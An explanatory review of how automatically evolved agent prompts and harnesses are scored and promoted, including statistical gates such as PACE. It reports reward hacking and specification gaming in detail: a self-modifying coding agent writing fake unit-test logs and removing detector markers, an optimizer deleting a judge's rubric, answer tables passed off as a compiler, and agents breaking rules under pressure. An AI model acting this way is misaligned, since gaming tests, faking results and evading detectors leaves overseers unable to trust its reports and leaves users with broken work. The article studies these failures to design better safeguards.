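# Deciding when automatically evolved prompts and agent policies may be deployed

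## How prompt and policy evolution loops work, and what promotion means

An AI agent built on a language model consists of the model, whose weights usually stay fixed after training, and the harness, which is the text and code around the model. The harness includes the prompt that describes the agent's job, the tools it may call, and the rules for what it keeps in memory and when it stops. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that changing the harness alone can produce large differences in performance with the same model. An agent's policy is whatever determines how it acts, so when the weights are fixed, the policy depends mostly on the harness.

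People used to improve harnesses by hand, and many still do. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a typical case. The developers of a sales agent read its call transcripts, found four faults and rewrote the prompt. In one, the agent read the prompt's list numbering aloud, so customers heard "Point number two". In another, the prompt's emphasis on politeness made the agent give way whenever a customer rambled.

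An evolution loop is a program that automates this work by repeatedly proposing changes to a prompt or policy, scoring them and keeping some. Its proposer writes new versions, called candidates. The version in use is the incumbent. Promotion means replacing the incumbent with a candidate, and the promotion gate is the rule or procedure for deciding whether to do so.

### One round of the loop

*CARE* (2026), a study of a customer-service agent in production, reproduces a conversation that went wrong. The customer named merchant A, but the agent looked up an order from merchant B that the system had suggested, and reported that it had been delivered three days earlier with no refund on record. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human agent, and nobody had checked the order the customer meant. The agent's instructions already said that if a customer rejects the current order, the agent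 must ask for the right one and must not reuse the earlier result.

Suppose the developer now runs a loop on this agent. The steps below follow published systems; the counts are made up.

1. **Run.** The program replays recorded conversations with the incumbent prompt in place, up to a chosen turn, and lets the agent carry on from there. It stores every message and tool call, and a grader marks each case as a pass or a fail.
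2. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the failed transcripts. *MemComposer* (2026) prints an instruction for this job: given the agent's rules, the customer's task and the grader's verdict, find the first turn where the agent's own output was wrong. A lookup that returned correct data never counts as the fault. Here the first wrong turn is the call that fetched merchant B's order after the customer had said A.
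3. **Propose.** The proposer turns the diagnosis into a small edit, say: "Before any lookup, compare the merchant the customer named with the merchant on the order card. If they differ, ask the customer to pick the order."
4. **Score.** The program runs both prompts on 40 other conversations. The incumbent passes 26 and the candidate 28. They disagree on eight cases, of which the candidate wins five and loses three.
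5. **Keep or drop.** Under the commonest rule the candidate wins, because 28 is more than 26, and the next round starts from it. With 26 or fewer passes it would have gone into the log and no further.

Designs divide these jobs differently. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a production loop, used mostly on contract review, in which one model call diagnoses and another rewrites. The diagnosing model may not suggest prompt text, because a model that does both jobs tends to produce an explanation that fits the edit it was about to make. The number of transcripts behind a diagnosis also matters. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that a single failed run mixes random slips with real flaws in the harness, so a proposer that reads one failure at a time keeps adding rules for problems that do not recur.

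### How the main proposers write new versions

The early proposers borrowed from genetic algorithms. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) keeps a population of prompts for tasks such as school arithmetic. It draws two prompts, compares their scores on random batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A language model makes the mutations by following an instruction such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and the program evolves those instructions as well. For one set of arithmetic problems, it produced a prompt consisting of the single word "SOLUTION". A reader would be unlikely to guess that this prompt scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for a rival method's best prompt.

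*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added recombination. The program picks two parent prompts, favouring high scorers, and a language model combines them and then alters the result. The program pools the new prompts with the old ones and keeps the best half. A second variant alters only the passages where two good prompts differ, on the theory that whatever they share is worth keeping. In both systems, scores guide nearly all of the search, and the model that writes the new prompt gets no information about why the old one failed.

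*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses reflection to improve prompts. A language model receives the current prompt, the record of what the agent did with it, the score, and any written feedback, such as an error message or a failed grading criterion, and then rewrites the prompt. The program keeps many prompts at once and scores each of them case by case on a second set. A prompt can become a parent if it has the top score on at least one case and no other prompt dominates it, meaning does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The eligible prompts form a Pareto set. A prompt that handles refunds well and a prompt that handles mistaken orders well can both survive, even if one has the lower average. Prompts that lead on more cases become parents more often. On four benchmarks with a small open model, choosing parents this way gained 12.4 percentage points over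 the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best prompt so far.

Other proposers also edit the harness's code. Researchers had already tried this by 2024, and many more systems did it in 2025 and 2026. In Meta-Harness, as *Harness-R1* (2026) summarises it, a coding agent searches over earlier candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed model edits the harness it runs in. A program groups failures that share a cause, and the model proposes several distinct, small edits, each aimed at one group. For one model on a benchmark of command-line tasks, three edits were kept: create the required output file early, use the correct format for structured content, and after 50 tool messages stop, sum up and run one targeted check. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. In *Hyperagents*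 (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces the edits.

Code can enforce rules that an agent may not follow when they are only in its prompt. In a small bug-fixing experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, a proposer that could change only the prompt wrote a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. On a second code repository, the share of runs that ended this way rose from three in 20 to six in 20. No runs did so in a version with code that blocked such exits.

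### The evaluator and its three sets of cases

The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score: the test cases, the labels giving the correct answers, the scoring code, and any model that judges. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail customer service, for example, a language model plays the customer, and scoring code checks the shop's database after the agent has finished. Such code cannot grade tone or the quality of an explanation, so developers often add an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs.

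Labels need more scrutiny than they usually get. Wahi also ran a loop that tuned a judge of code quality. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the 54 code folders in its test suite, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the suite measured only whether the judge agreed with another model.

Most designs prevent the proposer from changing the evaluator. In *HERA* (2026), for instance, the optimizer may change prompts, memory, tools, skills and control logic, but not the scoring rules, task specifications, data splits or budgets.

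The cases fall into three sets, which go by many names. The proposer may learn from the search set. The gate set is kept from the proposer, and candidates' scores on it decide promotion. The audit set is used only to check the gate's decisions. It must be separate because picking the highest scorer on any set of cases partly selects for luck, so the winner's score on the gate set tends to overstate its performance.

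Not every study has all three. The Self-Harness gate of Zhang and colleagues accepts an edit if the pass count rises on the held-in or held-out cases and falls on neither. The published gains are measured on those same held-out cases. Judging by the percentages, the command-line benchmark has only 21 of them, and some of the gain there probably comes from using the same cases to select edits.

### Two kinds of promotion

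Promoting a candidate can mean keeping it as material for further search or deploying it to users. Shah and Kathrotia list both as outcomes of the same final stage, where a validated edit goes into the default harness or into an archive from which later rounds can branch.

Deployment needs a stricter standard than the loop, because a bad version in deployment reaches customers, while one in the loop mostly wastes computation. It makes sense for the loop to keep a version with a mediocre average, since that version may contain the one idea a later version needs. The Hyperagents system of Zhang and colleagues evaluates each new variant and adds it to the archive, and performance affects only how often a variant becomes a parent.

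*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes an algorithm that makes this distinction as it evolves a written strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. A rewrite replaces the working version if it does no worse on held-out cases. It becomes the version the program returns only if it does strictly better than the best so far. If no rewrite does, the program returns the original agent.

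| System | To stay in the search | To be the final version | Audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt, Guo and colleagues | Score among the best on the development set | Highest score on the same set | Separate test set |
| GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues | Beat the parent on a small batch of search cases | Best average on a second set | Separate test set |
| Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues | No fall on held-in or held-out cases, a rise on one | The same rule | None |
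| Recursive self-evolving agent, Nguyen and colleagues | No fall on the gate set | Strict rise on the gate set | Separate test set |

Even the strictest entry in the third column only picks a winner among candidates. Whether to deploy that winner is a separate decision. This is easy to miss in a loop with a single incumbent and a single rule, because if the incumbent is also the version that serves customers, each accepted edit is a deployment.

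An archive also carries some risk. When a developer tightens the safety rules, its stored scores go out of date, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that older, unsafe variants can then continue to be used as parents unless someone retests them.

### Why a higher score can mislead

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes "keep it if the score went up" as the near-universal rule. This rule can fail in four ways, each of which can lead to a false promotion (promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent) or something worse.

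A candidate can be promoted by chance. In the example of 28 passes against 26, if the new prompt is no better, each of the eight disagreements is a coin toss, and the candidate comes out ahead about 36% of the time. Testing twenty such candidates this way against the incumbent would yield about seven promotions. ZayxShawn measured the effect with small language models and a reused set of 40 questions, in a setting where no large gain was available. The rule promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, and between 72% and 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh questions. Holding cases out does not remove the problem. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the best version from Nguyen and colleagues rose from 0.20 to 0.36 on the gate set, but it passed 40.0% of the 60 audit cases, one case fewer than the agent with no evolved text (41.7%).

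**Exploitation of the evaluator** (also called reward hacking or specification gaming) occurs when a candidate raises its score without doing the task better. In an early prototype of Wahi's code-quality loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, so the scoring code used a default rating of 3 out of 5. Every component worked as specified, but the default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the prompt without the guide.

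Recorded test cases can differ from live use. The customers in a recording were answering the old agent, so if the new prompt asks which order a customer means, the recording contains no reply and someone has to simulate one. Products, customers, software and the model can also change after the recording. Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness that a proposer had rewritten without a gate. It solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks with the model used during its evolution, but only 12 when they moved it to a stronger model.

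**Harm outside the score.** That same ungated harness had solved 17 tasks, compared with two for the original, but it used nearly four times as many tokens per task, which the pass rate does not measure. A score can also omit more serious problems. In some customer-service tasks the agent should refuse, and *MemComposer*'s instruction describes the agent's error as "that it wrote to the database at all". A score that counts resolved complaints would reward a prompt that led the agent to grant refunds it should have refused. The telesales developers toned down their agent's politeness, among other changes, and its ratings for sales drive and handling objections rose by roughly 20%, but a rating for sales drive does not measure whether customers felt pushed.

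The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints. There are four main competing views on what form that validation should take.

### Four views on the gate

- A statistical test on held-out cases should decide, so that a candidate advances only when luck is an unlikely explanation for its lead.
- Fixed, mechanical checks should have the last word, and a candidate that fails one should stay out however well a judging model rates it.
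- The evaluator should improve along with the agent, with new cases, corrected labels and better judges, because a loop eventually learns its way around any test that stands still.
- A named person should approve each promotion before the new version reaches users.

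## How evolved programs have exploited the tests that scored them

Supporters of all four views can accept that, since the 1990s, researchers who use automatic scores to evolve programs have repeatedly got programs that score well without doing the task. The early cases involved simulated creatures. Later ones involved software repair and, since 2025, agents built on language models.

### Simulated creatures and controllers

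The early prompt loops took their methods from evolutionary computation, where a rule called a fitness function scores each design. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered first-hand accounts of surprising results in that field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

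In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures, built of connected blocks, that could move across land. The fitness function was each creature's average ground speed over its life of ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall and rigid, and they got their speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Anyone watching the simulation could see the fault, and Sims removed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

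Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but this sometimes rewarded tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. By this score, some creatures jumped nearly ten times as high, but when Krcah watched them, they were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

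In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier, using a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations and became suspicious when near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were producing a force so large that the number overflowed in memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

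Of these experiments, Charles Ofria's most resembles a promotion gate. Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose replication could not speed up. At every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match the ordinary environment. This helped, but some organisms still passed because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, and so had a fair chance of appearing slow during the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its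 ancestors.

### Patches that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving patches, and it scores each patch by the number of test cases the patched program passes. Lehman and colleagues describe two of its odder results. In one, the tests for a broken sorting program checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In the other, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and the other candidates. The experimenters discovered this by reading the programs after perfect scores suddenly appeared.

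The evidence on GenProg, unlike the creature stories, includes a count. The system's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, reran the tests and examined every patch that passed. For comparison, they built a fourth system, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

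| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a patch that really passes the tests | With a correct patch | Passing patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

GenProg's developers had reported 414 patches, but 304 of them gave wrong output on the same tests that had accepted them, because of two different faults in the scoring code. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself a PHP program, and the scoring code ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that broke PHP could therefore break the test that should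 have caught it, and some crashes counted as passes.

The other 110 patches passed their tests, but only five were correct. The incorrect ones usually passed because one test exercised the faulty feature and no other test relied on it, so removing the feature satisfied the whole suite. One libtiff defect, for example, was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a known security hole that lets a remote attacker run code. In an earlier study of maintainability, developers had worked with some of GenProg's patches, but the study gave no indication that any developer had noticed the errors.

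Qi and colleagues then repaired the scoring code, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same cases. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not write the correct repairs. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. When a proposer can rarely write a correct candidate, a sound gate promotes almost nothing, and the developer at least learns that the proposer is the problem.

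### Loops that use language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes faked the use of its tools. The developers' account, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes a case in which the agent wrote a fake log of unit tests it had never run. The log entered the agent's context, and the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

The developers gave the loop a new objective of reducing this behaviour. Their detector relied on special markers in the record of tool use. Many of the resulting variants did address the problem. In others, the agent had removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and one of these variants got a perfect score because the detector could no longer identify the behaviour. The developers caught this through the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every change. They had hidden the detector's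 code from the agent, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports more frequent exploitation when the code was visible.

In the system's main runs, the score was the share of programming tasks solved, which rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The model that diagnosed failures had access to each task's private tests, so it could have suggested writing the answers into the agent. The developers read the logs and the modifications and found no sign of this, and the gains carried over to other models. One plausible reason the main runs differed from the detector case is that the agent's own code controlled what reached the detector, whereas the benchmark's tests ran on the finished work.

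*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which four researchers at the company Weco AI presented at a 2026 conference, measured how often a gain in the public score does not reflect real improvement. Each task had a public score, which the agent saw and the search used to pick candidates, and a private score, which the researchers used to check the gains. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, reprints the paper in full.

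One study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, where the agent speeds up small routines that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the routine alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used the new routine. Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. For these, the public score covered a limited set of test instances and the private score the full hidden suite. Three models attempted each task in five configurations, with three trials of 100 steps each. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not.

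By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were hacking. The definition covers plain exploits, such as a routine that works only for a few input sizes or one that switches off the calculations needed for training. It also covers a routine that is faster on its own but makes no measurable difference to training, perhaps because training spends little time in it. The percentages therefore measure how often a visible gain failed to carry over, which is more than the share of runs in which an agent cheated. The distinction matters less for a promotion gate, since the new version is no better at the real task in either case.

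The problem grew as the search went on, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100 on KernelBench. The study's abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, while its main text calls them the gap between success on the public score and success on the private one. The second description fits better, because the overall hacking rate of 73.8% is higher than the step-100 figure.

The researchers also asked the model to look for signs of exploitation in its own search. On KernelBench, this cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two of four settings and did not help in the other two. On ALE-Bench, it raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8% in one setting.

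*SpecBench* asks agents to build 30 whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In one run, the task was to build a C compiler. The search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, and chose this over the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

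Such flagrant cases were rare. Far more often, an agent had written parts that each passed their own test but did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

### Why selection finds flaws without any intent

No part of Sims's simulation had a concept of walking, so none of it could have cheated on purpose. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) states more generally that a process which keeps whatever scores well will concentrate on its evaluator's mistakes, whether or not any part of it represents them.

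A simple model shows how. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the loop keeps the highest score. The winner will tend to have high quality and also a large error in its favour. If quality and error vary independently and both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real, in expectation, is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and of error among the candidates. Say the error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Early in a search, when quality varies by 10 points, 80% of the lead is real. Later the easy improvements are gone and the remaining candidates differ in quality by only 3 points, and the real share drops to 26%. So even with an evaluator that never changes, later promotions deserve less trust than early ones.

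Some of that error is luck, and fresh cases will expose it. But a flaw in the evaluator rewards the same behaviour on every run, so a developer who repeats the measurement with the same scoring code will only become more confident in a wrong result.

Longer search also reaches rarer flaws. If each new candidate has a 1% chance of hitting a loophole that outscores honest work, the chance that at least one of n candidates has hit it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten candidates and 63% after a hundred. Once a candidate hits the loophole, the loop keeps the exploit and builds on it. If every task had the same constant chance of being hacked at each step, a hacking rate of 26.4% after ten steps would have reached 95% after a hundred, well above what the KernelBench study found. Some tasks therefore probably have a loophole that is easy to find, while others have none within reach.

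Lehman and colleagues also note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. For example, a body that falls over needs less design than one that walks. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the loopholes to compression. A score reduces a goal with many parts to one number, so behaviours that people would judge very differently can get the same score. A flawed grader may give equal credit to a valid proof and an invented one, even though the invented one takes less work to produce.

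Scoring errors harm selection only when they favour some behaviour the proposer can produce over better work. Wahi gives the example of an evaluator that scores everything too high by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so selection picks the same winner as it would with a perfect evaluator.

There is some evidence that changing what the score rewards changes how much exploitation survives. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of a loop that rewrote a research agent's code. Each candidate agent could see a public score while it worked on its tasks, but the loop used private scores, hidden from the agent, to decide whether to keep it. On a family of tasks that had played no part in selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the evolved one, compared with 39%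 for an agent that people had engineered over two years.

The loop did not select against hacking directly. A likely explanation is that an agent that games its public score tends to do badly on the private one and so drops out. This was a single run, and the final agent still hacked in about a third of cases.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

The anecdotes do not show how often evolved programs exploit their tests, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 highlights from 90 submissions. The counts from program repair and code optimization do give rates, but they come from settings where the candidate is a program and the visible tests cover only part of what it must do.

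How often agents try to cheat seems to depend heavily on the pressure they are under. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that would score well on a hidden test. An auditing model flagged attempted cheating in five of 117 runs, but the attempts did not raise any scores because the answers were in a separate container. When the researchers withheld the key that the new agent needed to call a model, the coding agents broke the rules in seven of eight trials.

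None of these studies measured how often exploitation affects ordinary prompt tuning, where a loop may try a few dozen wordings for an agent with a handful of tools. ZayxShawn's count of useless promotions, from small models on a reused question set, mostly reflects luck. Changing a prompt gives fewer ways to exploit a test than changing code, since a prompt cannot make an agent delete an answer file unless the agent has a tool that can. But a prompt can still exploit a judge's preferences. In one production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the agent's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's vocabulary, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

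*Reward hacking prevention*, part of Google Cloud's guide to its code-evolving system AlphaEvolve, tells users to expect programs that exploit the evaluation function. It advises them to check that code outside the editable region has not changed, and to test the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment ends.

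## The view that a statistical test on held-out cases should decide

People who hold this view think research on evolution loops has focused on the wrong part. Most of it has tried to improve proposers, while the rule that decides whether to keep a proposer's output is usually a bare comparison of two scores. ZayxShawn calls this rule the loop's "silent weak point". A run may apply it hundreds of times to the same small set of cases, much as a researcher might test hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset and publish whichever look significant. Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of evolving an agent's instructions and similarly concluded that reliability depends less on what the loop evolves than on the rule for keeping changes.

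On this view, promoting a candidate is a scientific claim that it will do better than the incumbent on the cases the agent will meet. The evidence should be strong enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. A rigorous gate leaves the agent as it was when the proposer is weak, while a lax gate lets even a good proposer fill the agent with changes that do nothing.

ZayxShawn considers three obvious remedies and finds each of them awkward for a loop that runs unattended:

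- A larger gate set reduces the noise, but only with the square root of its size. Halving the noise takes four times as many cases, and the number of comparisons keeps growing as the run goes on.
- A stricter threshold can allow for the number of tests, but the standard way of setting it requires knowing that number in advance, and an open-ended run has no fixed number.
- Fresh labelled cases in every round would solve the problem, but few developers have a steady supply.

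ZayxShawn's alternative is a test that remains valid however often the program checks the results and whenever it stops.

### How PACE tests a candidate

The method, PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, so neither gets an easier set. If both pass a case or both fail it, PACE discards the case as a tie because it doesn't show which is better. Every other case is a win or a loss for the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss.

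PACE then bets on the tosses. It starts with a wealth E of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on the candidate winning the next disagreement. After each one, the wealth changes by the rule

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. ZayxShawn sets λ to 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false promotion that the developer will accept for each candidate. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the cases run out first, the incumbent stays.

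| Wins | Losses | Final wealth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | Incumbent stays |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Promotion |
| 10 | 1 | 28.8 | Promotion |
| 5 | 1 | 3.8 | Incumbent stays |
| 5 | 3 | 0.95 | Incumbent stays |

PACE rejects a candidate with five wins and one loss on a gate set of 40 cases, although this is a gain of ten percentage points, which many developers would accept. The last row shows the customer-service candidate from the first section, which passed 28 cases to the incumbent's 26 and ends with slightly less wealth than it started with.

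The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. If the candidate is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. Suppose the wealth has probability q of ever reaching 20. A gambler who always stopped at that point would have an expected wealth of at least 20q. Since that cannot exceed 1, q is at most 1/20. This argument holds for any number of cases and whenever the program looks at the results, so PACE can check after every case and stop early. Repeated checks of an ordinary significance test would raise the chance of a lucky result.

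The 5% is an upper limit, and the true rate is often far lower. With eight disagreements, for example, a worthless candidate can reach the threshold only by winning all eight, a 1 in 256 chance. If the rule were simply to keep whichever scores higher, the same candidate would have a 36% chance of being kept.

A test this strict fails to approve some real improvements, and the size of the stake affects this more than it may seem. With a stake (λ) of 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. The customer-service candidate won five out of eight, or 62.5%. If it kept up that ratio over thousands of cases, the improvement would be beyond reasonable doubt, yet its wealth would drift towards zero. With a stake of 0.25, its wealth would pass 20 after roughly 470 cases. ZayxShawn warns that detecting marginal gains takes many disagreements,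 but a developer who expects small gains also needs a smaller stake.

*SAGE* (2026) also compares candidate and incumbent case by case, but applies a conventional significance level instead of betting. It modifies SkillOpt, a system that evolves an agent's written skills and keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Under *SAGE*'s replacement rule, the candidate must show a positive gain, have a p-value below α and satisfy one further limit.

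### What PACE did in experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on school arithmetic problems, using small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gate set had 40 problems, reused in every round, and the audit set had 120 others.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so each run had one large, known improvement (removing the instruction) among many doubtful ones. The smallest model could not do the arithmetic even without that instruction, so this experiment used only the other two models, with five runs for each rule. ZayxShawn also included a paired test with a fixed number of cases for comparison.

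| Model | Rule | Promotions per run | Share with no gain on the audit set | Gain in accuracy on the audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Keep if higher | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Keep if higher | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

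With the 1.5B model, all three rules produced equally accurate agents, but PACE made no pointless changes and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. With the 3B model, the simple rule sometimes accepted a harmful edit that greatly reduced the agent's accuracy. Its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE) that ZayxShawn does not treat the 20-point difference in averages as established.

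The fixed-size paired test did as well as PACE, so these results support paired testing more than betting in particular. The argument for betting is that it adapts the number of cases to the strength of the evidence. When ZayxShawn varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the gate set from 20 to 80 cases, PACE found the planted improvement at every setting. A test corrected for multiple comparisons missed it altogether at the strictest level. ZayxShawn writes that the fixed-size test also degraded, but gives no figures.

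An improvement of 57 points is easy to detect, so a further run with a milder handicap is more informative. In that run, the available gain was about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of them and made no false promotions. The simple rule gained all 18 and finished with a slightly better agent, although 17% of its promotions were harmful.

The second experiment had no planted improvement. The agent's answers were partly random, as they often are in deployment, and each rule had three runs per model. The simple rule promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless. As a result, the 0.5B model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 1.5B model lost 3.1 on average, but its runs varied so much that the loss could be chance, and the 3B model lost nothing. PACE made only two promotions in the nine runs, neither of which helped, and accuracy stayed about the same. Results were much the same on a second set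 of arithmetic problems and a set of multiple-choice science questions.

These experiments show convincingly that the simple rule keeps accepting changes that do nothing. They are weaker evidence that those changes do harm, since the loss was clear only for the smallest model. All three models are also far less capable than those used in current agents, and the loop edited only a prompt. ZayxShawn says the method's use in richer loops has been argued for but not demonstrated.

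### Whether a plain held-out comparison is enough

Nguyen and colleagues also make the gate central to their system, RSEA, which evolves the written strategy, skills and procedures described in the first section. RSEA decides whether to promote a rewrite by comparing held-out scores directly, without a significance test.

They compared RSEA with the unmodified agent and five other methods on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), questions that require web search and other tools (GAIA), the retail tasks of τ-bench, and simulated online shopping (WebShop). RSEA succeeded on 69.3% of the household tasks, and the unmodified agent on 64.6%. RSEA made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

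The best evidence for having some gate comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a rival method that rewrites its notes as it works and has no held-out check. It scored 70.7% on the household tasks, slightly better than RSEA. On the shopping tasks it averaged 0.136, compared with 0.429 for the unmodified agent, a loss large enough for a plain comparison to catch. RSEA's rewrites also did worse on the held-out shopping cases, so its gate rejected all of them and returned the original agent.

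Nguyen and colleagues also ran RSEA on the household tasks without held-out selection, choosing versions by their scores on the search set. The chosen version passed 100% of those cases but only 66.7% of the test cases. They describe this 33-point drop as severe overfitting, and it shows how misleading a search score can be. On this benchmark, held-out selection mainly prevented an inflated estimate of performance. With it, RSEA passed 67.3% of the test cases, only 0.6 points more than without it, and both versions did better than the unmodified agent's 63.6%.

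The two papers both emphasize gates, but they conflict on when to promote. Nguyen and colleagues recommend promotion on any rise in the held-out score as a safeguard, while ZayxShawn calls this rule greedy and blames it for false promotions. RSEA's rule for keeping a rewrite in the search is looser still, because a tie is enough. Nguyen and colleagues call their method "monotone-safe", but they guarantee only that the returned version never scored below the original agent on the gate set. It may be no better on other cases, or even worse.

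In their own τ-bench run, for example, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 on the gate set but did not improve on the audit set. The gate set rise was probably from five to nine passes out of 25. PACE would have rejected the change. Even if there had been four wins and no losses, the wealth would have reached only 5.1, and each further win paired with a loss would have cut it by a quarter.

Both papers can be right about what they tested. Nguyen and colleagues mostly compare a held-out check with no check, and their main example is a collapse that any check would detect. ZayxShawn compares a bare check with a significance test over a long run of small changes. Which situation a developer faces depends on how much an agent's score varies when the agent has not changed.

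Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, measured this directly. In each round of their benchmark, the gate scores the current agent and the proposed one on 20 validation tasks and accepts the proposal unless it scores lower. As a control, they ran the loop with a proposer that returned the same agent every time. On a set of office tasks, such as listing files and publishing an index of them, an unchanged agent built on GLM 5.3 passed 11 of the 20 validation tasks (55%) in one run and 6 (30%) in the next. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but models served over the internet can still give different answers to the same input.

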